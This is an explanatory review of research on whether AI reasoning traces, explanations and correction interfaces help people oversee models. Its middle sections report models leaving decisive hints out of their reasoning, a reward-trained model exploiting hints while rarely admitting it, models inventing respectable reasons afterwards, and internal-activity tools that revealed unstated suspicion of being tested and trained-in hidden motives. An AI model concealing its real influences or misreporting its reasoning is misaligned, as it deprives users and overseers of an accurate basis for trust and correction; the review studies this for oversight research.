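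The researchers asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged 20 candidates from ratings of their education and experience. They then judged 20 more with a third rating, personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined the correct decisions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave advice throughout but never saw the personality rating, and participants knew this. For every candidate, participants made an initial decision before seeing the advice and a final one afterward. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

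Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a brief version of the reasoning (one paragraph) or an extensive one (several paragraphs). In the first 20 rounds, final decisions matched the recommendation 88.7% of the time without reasoning, 90.0% with the brief version and 90.7% with the extensive one. Once participants had the extra rating, agreement fell in every group, as it should have, but it fell further without reasoning (to 77.3%) than with the brief version (81.3%) or the extensive one (81.7%). The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the extensive one.

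People in all three groups evidently used what they knew, so "crowds out" is a strong phrase for an effect of two or three points. The gain in accuracy from the earlier rounds to the later ones is also hard to interpret. Visible reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the earlier rounds, when following the model was a good idea, and this would shrink the gain even if they did no worse later. The agreement figures are clearer evidence that people deferred too much when they had the better information.

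Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often when the design made them think first. In the hiring task, everyone answered first, and those who then read the model's reasoning still moved closer to its answer. Answering first may help, but it evidently doesn't cancel the effect of persuasive reasoning.

The paragraphs were unusually persuasive because of how the researchers produced them, which only the paper's appendix describes. Gemini's raw reasoning was too long to show, so for the extensive version they told a model to read it and write "THREE alternative reasons that support the final decision". For the brief version, they asked for a clear and unambiguous decision and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Chen and colleagues note that a model's reasoning naturally contains signs of inconsistency and uncertainty, which might help people judge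 it. Their editing probably removed many of those signs. The experiment is therefore good evidence about short, confident arguments for a recommendation, which may resemble the summaries in commercial products, but weaker evidence about raw reasoning.

### Solving problems with a model

People who had to solve problems themselves did worse when they saw raw traces. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who saw full traces solved an average of 5.46 out of ten law-school admission problems, compared with 6.11 for those who saw summaries and 6.18 for those who saw only answers. The researchers had predicted that both full traces and summaries would help. The models each scored 5, so all three groups did somewhat better than the models alone.

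The low score of the full-trace group has at least two other possible causes. The other groups used GPT-5, which does not reveal its full traces, so the researchers gave this group a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. They chose problems on which both models scored the same, but the smaller one may still have made different mistakes or written less clearly. People in this group also had to press a button to see the final answer, and could continue without pressing it. The researchers argue that the button should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would make the low score more surprising. But some people might equally have read a long trace without seeing the final answer.

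The finding that summaries increased trust without improving scores is more reliable, because people who saw summaries and people who saw only answers both used GPT-5, and neither group had a button to press.

Participants in every group thought they had solved about eight problems (7.92 with answers only, 7.91 with full traces and 8.07 with summaries). Fernandes and colleagues write that full traces inflated people's confidence, but people shown full traces gave no higher estimates than those shown only answers. They did worse and didn't notice. No format helped people recognize which of their own answers were right. The AUC was 0.59 with answers only or summaries and 0.56 with full traces, and people's estimates of their scores were almost unrelated to their real scores.

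People's accounts of how they used the model help explain this. About 35% of those who saw full traces said they used the model as their main source of answers, against 28% of those who saw summaries. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described working out their own answer and comparing it with the model's. Several people in the full-trace group asked the model for shorter responses, and one complained that its responses were "so incredibly long".

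The participants also had little reason to read carefully. The researchers offered them a bonus of 40 pence for estimating their own score correctly, not for solving more problems. If people weigh the effort of checking against its rewards, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, many would skim a long trace under these conditions. Palod's participants earned money for each correct judgement, which may be one reason they benefited more from the traces.

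People also found the assistant more interesting and enjoyable when it showed its reasoning, and those who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more, even after the researchers controlled for trust. The researchers suggest that people take a smooth interaction as a sign that they did well. The causation could also run the other way, since people rated the assistant after the task, and those who thought they had done well may have remembered it more fondly.

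### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

None of these results shows whether people can find mistakes in a model's reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting mistakes. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. In some cases the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

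| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust fell most when the errors were easiest to see, which is a modest success for visible reasoning. People who reported a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed one gave it 3.12, almost the same as for reasoning without planted errors. The researchers take this as a sign that people keep trusting the system when they miss an error. But the researchers could not control who noticed an error, so the difference may also have arisen because people who disliked the verdict looked harder for one.

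Missing steps are a more serious problem because the text contains nothing false. A chatbot's reasoning about ibuprofen might discuss stomach irritation sensibly and never mention blood pressure. Only someone who already knew that blood pressure mattered would notice the gap. Park and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to examine the reasoning of six models on 200 situations, and it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of cases. Some of these steps may have been too obvious to spell out, in which case people were right not to object.

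Using another model as a checker doesn't fully solve this. The six models found only 30% to 68% of the planted omissions. Specifically prompting the checker to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but the checker then also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning.

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, using words such as "might" or "definitely". People reported errors 50.4% of the time when the reasoning was hedged and 40.5% of the time when it was confident, while trust hardly changed. These averages are so low that they seem to include the reasoning without planted errors. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

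A direct question about errors probably makes people more alert than they would be using a chatbot at home. On the other hand, moral judgements are hard to check, and people may do better with arithmetic. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. These included an ordinary step-by-step explanation, one that stated a plan and then carried it out, and one that split the problem into smaller ones. The researchers planted a single error in some of the texts and asked 50 people, recruited through class announcements, to find it.

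| Layout | Found the planted error | Reported an error in sound reasoning | Chose it as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

The layout that people liked best was among the worst for finding errors. More headings and structure may make reasoning look better organized while spreading a mistake across several parts. But each participant saw each layout only once in this part of the study, so every rate is based on a few dozen judgements at most. Only two more people preferred the most popular layout than the runner-up, and the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% may be only about three false alarms. The result for planted errors is harder to dismiss, at least for the comparison between ordinary steps and a plan.

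*Seeing the reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 68 people. Correct reasoning increased trust and led people to take the AI's advice more often than incorrect reasoning did. Expressions of certainty also increased trust and use of the advice, while expressions of uncertainty reduced both. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect. People's response to expressed certainty is useful if the model sounds certain only when it is right, and harmful otherwise.

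### Contradictions and sources

Contradictions also helped people in an experiment with ordinary factual questions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers had ChatGPT write the explanations and told it which answer to justify.

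| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers came without explanations or sources. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although people still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

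Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Since only three questions had contradictions, something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Either way, people usually accepted these answers even though the explanations disproved them.

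Explanations also made people less inclined to question the system. The share who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question fell from 71.4% to 28.2% when a right answer came with an explanation, and from 65.3% to 27.6% when a wrong answer did. This matters for control because a follow-up question is one of the few ways a chatbot user can test an answer or correct a misunderstanding, and an explanation that satisfies people may stop them from asking one.

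Sources can help only if people open them or notice where they lead. In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When people did click, their final answers were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may explain only part of the difference.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested how irrelevant sources affect people's trust in an answer. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers took the links at random from other people's questions.

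Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. According to the abstract, even random citations increased trust, but the analysis supports this only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Individual ratings varied by more than two points, so a difference of 0.13 could easily be chance. The result is still a little worrying, because an answer about the distance to the Moon should arguably lose trust if it cites an unrelated source.

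Most participants did not find out that the random citations were irrelevant, because they moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. When they did check a random citation, their trust was no higher than for answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). Checking therefore removed any trust the irrelevant link had added. But the experiment measured only trust, not whether people trusted correct answers more than wrong ones.

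### Conflicting results and missing participants

Visible reasoning made people more favourable to the model in most of these experiments, whether the researchers measured trust, agreement or acceptance. The results varied much more on whether it improved people's judgement. Text written to support an answer seems to persuade people without informing them much. In Kim's experiment, ChatGPT's justifications increased agreement with wrong answers. The edited reasoning in the hiring task did the same, at least where the model's missing information made its advice worse. In Palod's experiment, people accepted wrong answers most often when they saw the one-sided argument, and no more often than usual when they saw the raw trace.

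This is not enough reason to show people raw traces, because Fernandes and colleagues found such poor results with them. The results may differ because their participants had to solve each problem, while Palod's only had to accept or reject an answer. A long trace may contain useful signs that a model is struggling without making the right solution easier to find. An experiment that gave the same traces to people doing both tasks would test this explanation.

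Findings on the length of explanations also differ. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident. In the hiring task, one paragraph had about the same effect on agreement as several, and in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, trust was about the same with summaries and full traces. Perhaps most of the effect comes from the first good reason.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. Both would likely increase if the model was usually right and people followed it, so this result is compatible with the others.

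Few experts have taken part in this research. Most participants were online workers, and the rest were mainly students and volunteers. More than half of the people in the hiring task said they had some experience of hiring, but it was of little use because the study used an invented formula to define a good candidate. Chen and colleagues suggest that real experts might rely more on their own knowledge, or might be especially easy to persuade with the jargon of their field. A pharmacist who read the chatbot's reasoning would probably notice if it never mentioned blood pressure, but a busy one might not read three paragraphs of it.

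The experiments also provide little evidence about people who have used the same system for months. Most participants took part in a single session, and those in the hiring task never learned which of their decisions were right. With feedback, people might learn that a certain kind of hesitation in a trace often precedes a mistake, but they might also stop reading the traces. In the citation experiment, people did not check less often as they went through their ten questions, and finding a random citation did not significantly lower their trust in later answers. However, the ten questions took only about 17 minutes, which is hardly long enough to form a habit.

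Researchers also can't reliably identify careful users by asking them. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when they worked with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others. The researchers suggest a longer study of whether repeated exposure to confident traces makes people worse at recognizing their own mistakes, even on tasks they could always do without help.

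## Tests of whether displayed reasoning shows how the answer was produced

The experiments with readers mostly left open whether the displayed reasoning had much bearing on how the model reached its answer. How much that matters depends on what the reader uses the reasoning for. Suppose the person with the headache had written, "I assume ibuprofen is fine with my tablets?" The chatbot agrees, mainly because the wording suggested that answer, and adds three paragraphs about doses and kidneys. The person can still use those paragraphs to check the answer by comparing each claim with the leaflet in the packet, regardless of why the chatbot made it.

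The same paragraphs would mislead someone who wanted to know how the chatbot works. The reader would conclude that it had weighed doses and kidney function, and would expect the same answer to the same question asked in a more worried tone. The argument for human-centred AI depends on this second use, because it requires explanations that help people understand a system well enough to predict it and to know what to change to get a different result. An unfaithful explanation can't help them do that, even if they read it closely.

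### The hint test

Researchers can't simply compare a reasoning trace with the computation behind it, because the computation is a vast amount of arithmetic. Instead, they add one influence of their own and see whether the trace mentions it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
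3. If the model now answers C, treat the hint as the cause of the change. Otherwise, set the case aside.
4. Check whether the reasoning for the second answer acknowledges the hint.

The test measures the share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the reasoning omits the hint, it leaves out something that decided the answer. The test is narrow, because even reasoning that mentions the hint may be invented elsewhere.

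Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, in which the correct option was always in the same position in the prompt's examples. (Chain of thought is the researchers' name for step-by-step reasoning text.) GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

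Those models wrote out their reasoning only when prompted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to reason at length before answering. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is no sign of full disclosure. A model that learned through further training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

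An unfaithful trace can still help someone check the answer. In an example that Barez and colleagues describe, a trigonometry problem came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model calculated a cosine of 0.8, rewrote it as 4/5 and concluded that the answer was 4. The trace never mentioned the hint, but a reader who knew some arithmetic could see that the last step did not follow.

### Results for newer models

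Both models in the Anthropic study are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which people can download and run, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often.

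Young used a second method, which searched each trace for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods often gave different results.

| Hint | Answers changed, of 5,976 | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
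| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed most on the hint that gave a professor's opinion. The phrase search counted any trace that mentioned what the professor believed, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can note that a professor favours C and then argue for C as if on the merits, which would pass the phrase search but fail Claude Sonnet 4's test. A reader of that trace would know the professor's view but not how much it had influenced the answer.

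The low figure for the hint that gave the model's earlier answer may be partly an artefact. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and almost any change of wording can change an answer that a model is unsure about. If chance alone had moved 2% of answers to the hinted option, it would account for about 120 cases. The hint would not have influenced those answers, so a trace that didn't mention any influence would be accurate. Those cases would make up 18% of the answers that changed after this hint, but only 4% of those that changed after the stolen-key hint.

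DeepSeek-R1's measured faithfulness rate depends heavily on these choices. The Anthropic team found 39%, while James Chua and Owain Evans found 59%, according to Barez and colleagues. Young found 74.8% with one method and 94.8% with the other, and suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model explain the gap from the Anthropic figure. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which the same model reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. These results suggest that models frequently leave out decisive influences, and that nobody can give users a percentage to apply to a particular trace. The higher figures don't establish that models have become more honest since 2025.

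Many users read only the final answer, so they would usually not learn about the hint. A keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93% of traces and no final answers. Young thinks the models suppress what they know. But the answers may omit the hint because they have less room for such remarks than a thousand-word trace, and because nobody asked the models to list their influences.

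### Asking the model for its reasons

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to explain it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's explanation would give the true reason, which they knew because they had planted it.

The researchers asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 lists had one item that the models almost always included. For the scientists, this was Albert Einstein. At the start of the model's reasoning, the researchers then inserted a reason to leave that item out, so that the model continued as if it had written the reason itself. Some reasons were extreme ("I must avoid Einstein because HE IS A HUMAN"). Others were plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Finally, the researchers asked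 the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

| Model | Listed the item despite an extreme reason | Admitted an extreme reason | Listed the item despite a plausible reason | Admitted a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time. The text in a trace can therefore change the answer, which is encouraging for people who read traces. The models' later explanations were much worse. They usually gave a respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields, even though the real one was visible in the models' own earlier text. At least some replies referred to that text, so the models had not simply lost access to it.

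The figures for plausible reasons may understate how often DeepSeek-R1 admitted them. According to the paper, the researchers asked the follow-up question after all 30,000 responses, including those that had listed the item and so had no omission to explain. If that is right, excluding those responses raises DeepSeek-R1's rate to as much as 63% for plausible reasons, but only from 5% to 7% for extreme ones.

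Hao and colleagues also found that the smallest model's internal activity while it invented explanations resembled patterns associated with flattery and, less strongly, dishonesty. They describe the models as concealing the influence. The correlations they highlight are the highest for any item, up to 0.56, and are weak evidence of anything like an intention to hide it. Either way, a trace written before the answer gives a user better evidence of how the model reached it than an explanation the user asks for afterwards.

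Asking about a specific influence may work better. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports more than 9,000 tests on 11 models, which almost never mentioned hints unprompted but reported noticing them when asked directly. These findings may be compatible, because "Did you notice a hint?" identifies the possible influence, unlike "Why did you leave out Einstein?" Users can ask such a specific question only if they already suspect the answer. For example, the person with the headache would have to suspect that the phrase "I assume" had affected the reply before asking about it.

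### Whether a trace counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that displayed reasoning is not an explanation of the model, and that researchers should stop presenting it as one without further checks. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented it this way, including 16 of 42 on medical AI. They consider a trace faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the steps include everything relevant that influenced the answer.

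Traces can fail each condition even when no one has planted a hint. A model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next line without comment. The written steps would not have led to the answer, so something else produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with other shortcuts, but when asked how it had done so, it described carrying the one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, including cases where models argued for the same answer to two questions that could not both have that answer. Unfaithful reasoning was less common in models trained to reason, but it still occurred.

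Barez and colleagues think the cause may be how language models are built. A model processes many things in parallel and may reach an answer by several routes at once, but a trace has to present steps in sequence, so at best it describes one of those routes. This is plausible, though they acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from smaller models.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful, since any prose summary of a parallel process has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had room to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

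The distinction is sound, and it is a good reason not to call every omission a lie. But it is less help to someone trying to understand a system. If the phrasing of their question decided the answer, that is the fact they most needed the trace to include. Readers in the experiment by Park and colleagues often overlooked missing steps, so they would probably not have noticed this omission.

Another reply is that when a task is too hard for a snap answer, the model has to do some of the work in text. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, explains that a model can give only a snap answer in a single pass, so for harder problems it writes down intermediate thoughts and repeatedly feeds them back in. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that chains of thought may be highly informative even when they fail tests of faithfulness.

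The hint test is a poor guide to such tasks, because copying a letter from a hint takes no working out. A model can do it in one pass, whatever reasoning it writes. A long calculation does need working out, and an error partway through the written steps may have caused the wrong answer. So traces are probably most informative on problems like the engineering entrance exam, and least informative where the model could have answered at once. The ibuprofen question is closer to the second kind, because a large model has very likely learned the standard advice and can repeat it without written steps.

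The boundary between the two kinds of task is also moving. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that problems are harder to detect by reading it. Neither finding comes from a hint test, but both weaken the reply. As models do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will force them to write out their reasoning.

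### Summaries of the reasoning

Almost all of the newer hint tests described here used open models. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because outsiders can't see their full traces. Fernandes and colleagues note that several commercial systems show summaries instead.

A summary of a reasoning trace may omit details that were in the trace, which may itself omit what produced the answer. As an invented example, suppose a trace includes the deciding influence 75% of the time and the summary keeps that detail in 60% of those cases. The reader then learns of it 45% of the time. Even a summary that always kept the detail would only raise this to 75%.

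A summary's omissions depend on the instructions its writer was given. A writer asked for reasons that support the decision, as in the hiring experiment, would tend to leave out a remark such as "the user seems to expect a yes". A company that wanted short, readable summaries might lose the same remark unintentionally. The summary could still help users check the answer, since its claims about dose or kidney function are as easy to look up as before. But users can't tell whether the trace contained doubts that the summary left out.

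### Translating internal activity into text

Some researchers have stopped relying on what models write and try to read their internal activity directly. A model processing text represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn activations into ordinary prose.

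Researchers train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, on the theory that a description must contain the right information if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it. The trained systems recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

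That goal doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so two copies of a model could in principle develop a private code. The researchers reduced this risk by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text and penalizing them for drifting too far from normal language. In one test of the descriptions, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet to complete, and the description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the difference back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time, but that is still better evidence than a plausible description alone.

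The descriptions sometimes include things the trace leaves out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions showed signs of that suspicion 16% of the time. The figure for real conversations was under 1%, so the method does not find suspicion everywhere. Nobody can check the 16% directly, because there is no independent record of what the model suspected.

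In another test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. With the descriptions, it still usually failed, but it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Checking the text easily exposes that kind of error, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes rather than single claims, and looks for support from other methods. Producing the descriptions also takes a lot of computation, because the system writes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation it describes.

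Related tools do less and may be easier to check. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved method for listing the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. They report that it detected the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, but ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

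By December 2026, Anthropic was using tools that translate internal activity into text as a basis for monitors on its working systems, but Lindsey judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools are for developers and auditors, who can compare many descriptions and follow up the odd ones, not for a user with a single answer about combining tablets. Even an accurate translation would only tell that user what had influenced the chatbot's answer, perhaps that it took "I assume" as a request for a yes. The user would still need the leaflet or a pharmacist to find out whether the combination was safe.

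## Trials of interfaces that let people correct, edit or contest

The last premise of the argument for human-centred AI is that people control a system if they have calibrated trust in it and some means of acting on that trust. Researchers have tested letting people adjust a system's output, correct the model that produces it, edit its reasoning or plan before it acts, or challenge its decision afterwards. Many trials introduce an explanation and a new control at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

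### Adjusting a forecast

People often stop using a forecasting formula once they know it makes mistakes, even if they do worse without it, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect formula if they could change its forecasts a little. Participants used nine facts about each high-school student to predict the student's percentile rank on a maths test. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model, which the researchers said was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

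In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The people who could make changes also forecast more accurately, mainly because fewer of them relied on their own judgement.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could change the model's forecasts. The model was chosen by 47% of people who could change nothing, 71% of those who could change each forecast by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68% of those who could change it by up to 2. Even if people always moved the forecast in the right direction, changes of up to 2 percentiles would cut the average error only from 17.5 to about 15.5 percentiles. People evidently wanted some say in the forecast, but cared much less about how far they could change it.

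The third experiment assigned each of 818 people a method for making ten forecasts. People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied than those who couldn't, and people who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles were no less satisfied than those who could adjust them freely. But people who could adjust freely made significantly larger errors than people who had to accept the model's forecasts. Everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 18.2 for those who chose the model alone, 20.3 for those who chose to adjust freely and 24.5 for those who chose to use only their own judgement.

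These experiments separate the effect of control from that of explanation fairly well. Everyone read the same description of the model, and nobody learned why it had made a particular forecast, so people became more willing to use it without understanding it any better. Opacity may not have been what made them reluctant to use it. In a further experiment, letting people make small changes raised the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%.

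Giving people control improved the results mainly because it made them more willing to use the model. Their corrections added very little. This fits the argument for human-centred AI less well than it fits Pagliari and colleagues' proposal that feeling in control leads to acceptance. Acceptance helped here because the model performed better than the participants, but the same small amount of control might also lead people to accept a model that performs worse than they do.

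Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that adjustments often made the forecasts worse, but they think this is worth accepting to get people to use the model. They add that larger adjustments can help when people have important information that the model lacks.

### Correcting the model

Adjusting a forecast doesn't change the model, so the model will make the same mistake next time. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that let people correct the model itself. EluciDebug sorted emails into those about hockey and those about baseball. It had learned from only ten messages and had another 1,185 to sort.

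Forty participants saw which words the program used to sort messages and how strongly each word pointed to hockey or baseball. They could add or remove words, or drag a bar to change how much a word mattered. They could also file messages under the right topic for the program to learn from. Another 37 participants could only file messages and saw no explanations. Everyone had half an hour to make the program as accurate as possible.

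The program was simple enough for people to edit its actual calculation. For each topic, it estimated the probability of a word like this:

probability of the word = (p + F) / (sum of p for all words + sum of F for all words)

Here F is the number of times the word appears in messages on that topic, and p is a starting count, normally 1, that keeps the probability of a rare word above zero. Dragging a word's bar changes its p. In an invented example, the program uses ten words, which appear a total of 90 times in the hockey messages. One of them, "ice", appears once, so its probability is (1 + 1) / (10 + 90), or 2%. If the user raises the starting count for "ice" to 10, the probability becomes (10 + 1) / (19 + 90), or about 10%, and the word becomes much stronger evidence for hockey.

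The bars showed quantities that the program actually used, so the explanation was faithful and any edit to it took effect. Nobody can yet guarantee the same of a language model's reasoning trace.

After half an hour, the programs of people with explanations and editable words had an F1 score of 0.85, against 0.77 for the others. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of messages filed under a topic that belonged there with the share of the topic's messages that the program found. The people with explanations and editable words had also done less work, filing an average of 47 messages compared with 182.

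Those scores came from programs that used a short list of words. The result reversed when Kulesza and colleagues retrained the programs on every word in the messages each person had filed. The programs from people without explanations now scored 0.94 and the others 0.87, because the people without explanations had filed almost four times as many messages. The most accurate programs in the study therefore came from people who had supplied many right answers without seeing an explanation. This casts some doubt on the premise that control requires understanding, though editing words was still the better method for anyone with little time or few examples.

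People with explanations understood the program better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how it worked, compared with 10.4 for those without. But only they could see a list of important words during the test. Few people in either group realized that the number of messages in each folder also affected the predictions. Across all 77 participants, those who understood the program better tended to train it better (a correlation of 0.28). This could be because one group had both the explanations and the extra tools. The trial can't show how much each contributed.

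*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) used the same hockey and baseball task to separate the effects of explanations and feedback. It assigned 180 people to six groups, half of which saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Within each half, one group could give no feedback, one could give the right topic, and one could suggest three words for the model to use. The model's predictions were correct about three-quarters of the time. The table shows the share of each group who agreed that they would feel frustrated using the model.

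| Feedback people could give | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% |
| The right topic | 27% | 62% |
| Useful words | 23% | 48% |

Explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting of this model, while the chance to give feedback had the opposite effects. People were worst off when they could see what was wrong with the model but could do nothing about it. The loss of trust may have been reasonable, since a model that is wrong a quarter of the time probably relies on some irrelevant words, but the team didn't test whether explanations helped people recognize its mistakes.

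A second experiment used a model that was right about 95% of the time. People were less frustrated with it, but they trusted it less if they had to suggest words without first seeing which words the model used. A request for detailed corrections may make little sense to people who don't know what they are correcting.

This trial separates explanation from control more cleanly than the others, but it concerns only how people felt. Participants believed that the model would learn from their feedback after 20 emails, but the researchers never updated it, so how well the model used corrections could not affect people's reactions. Trust therefore rose even though the feedback had no effect on the model.

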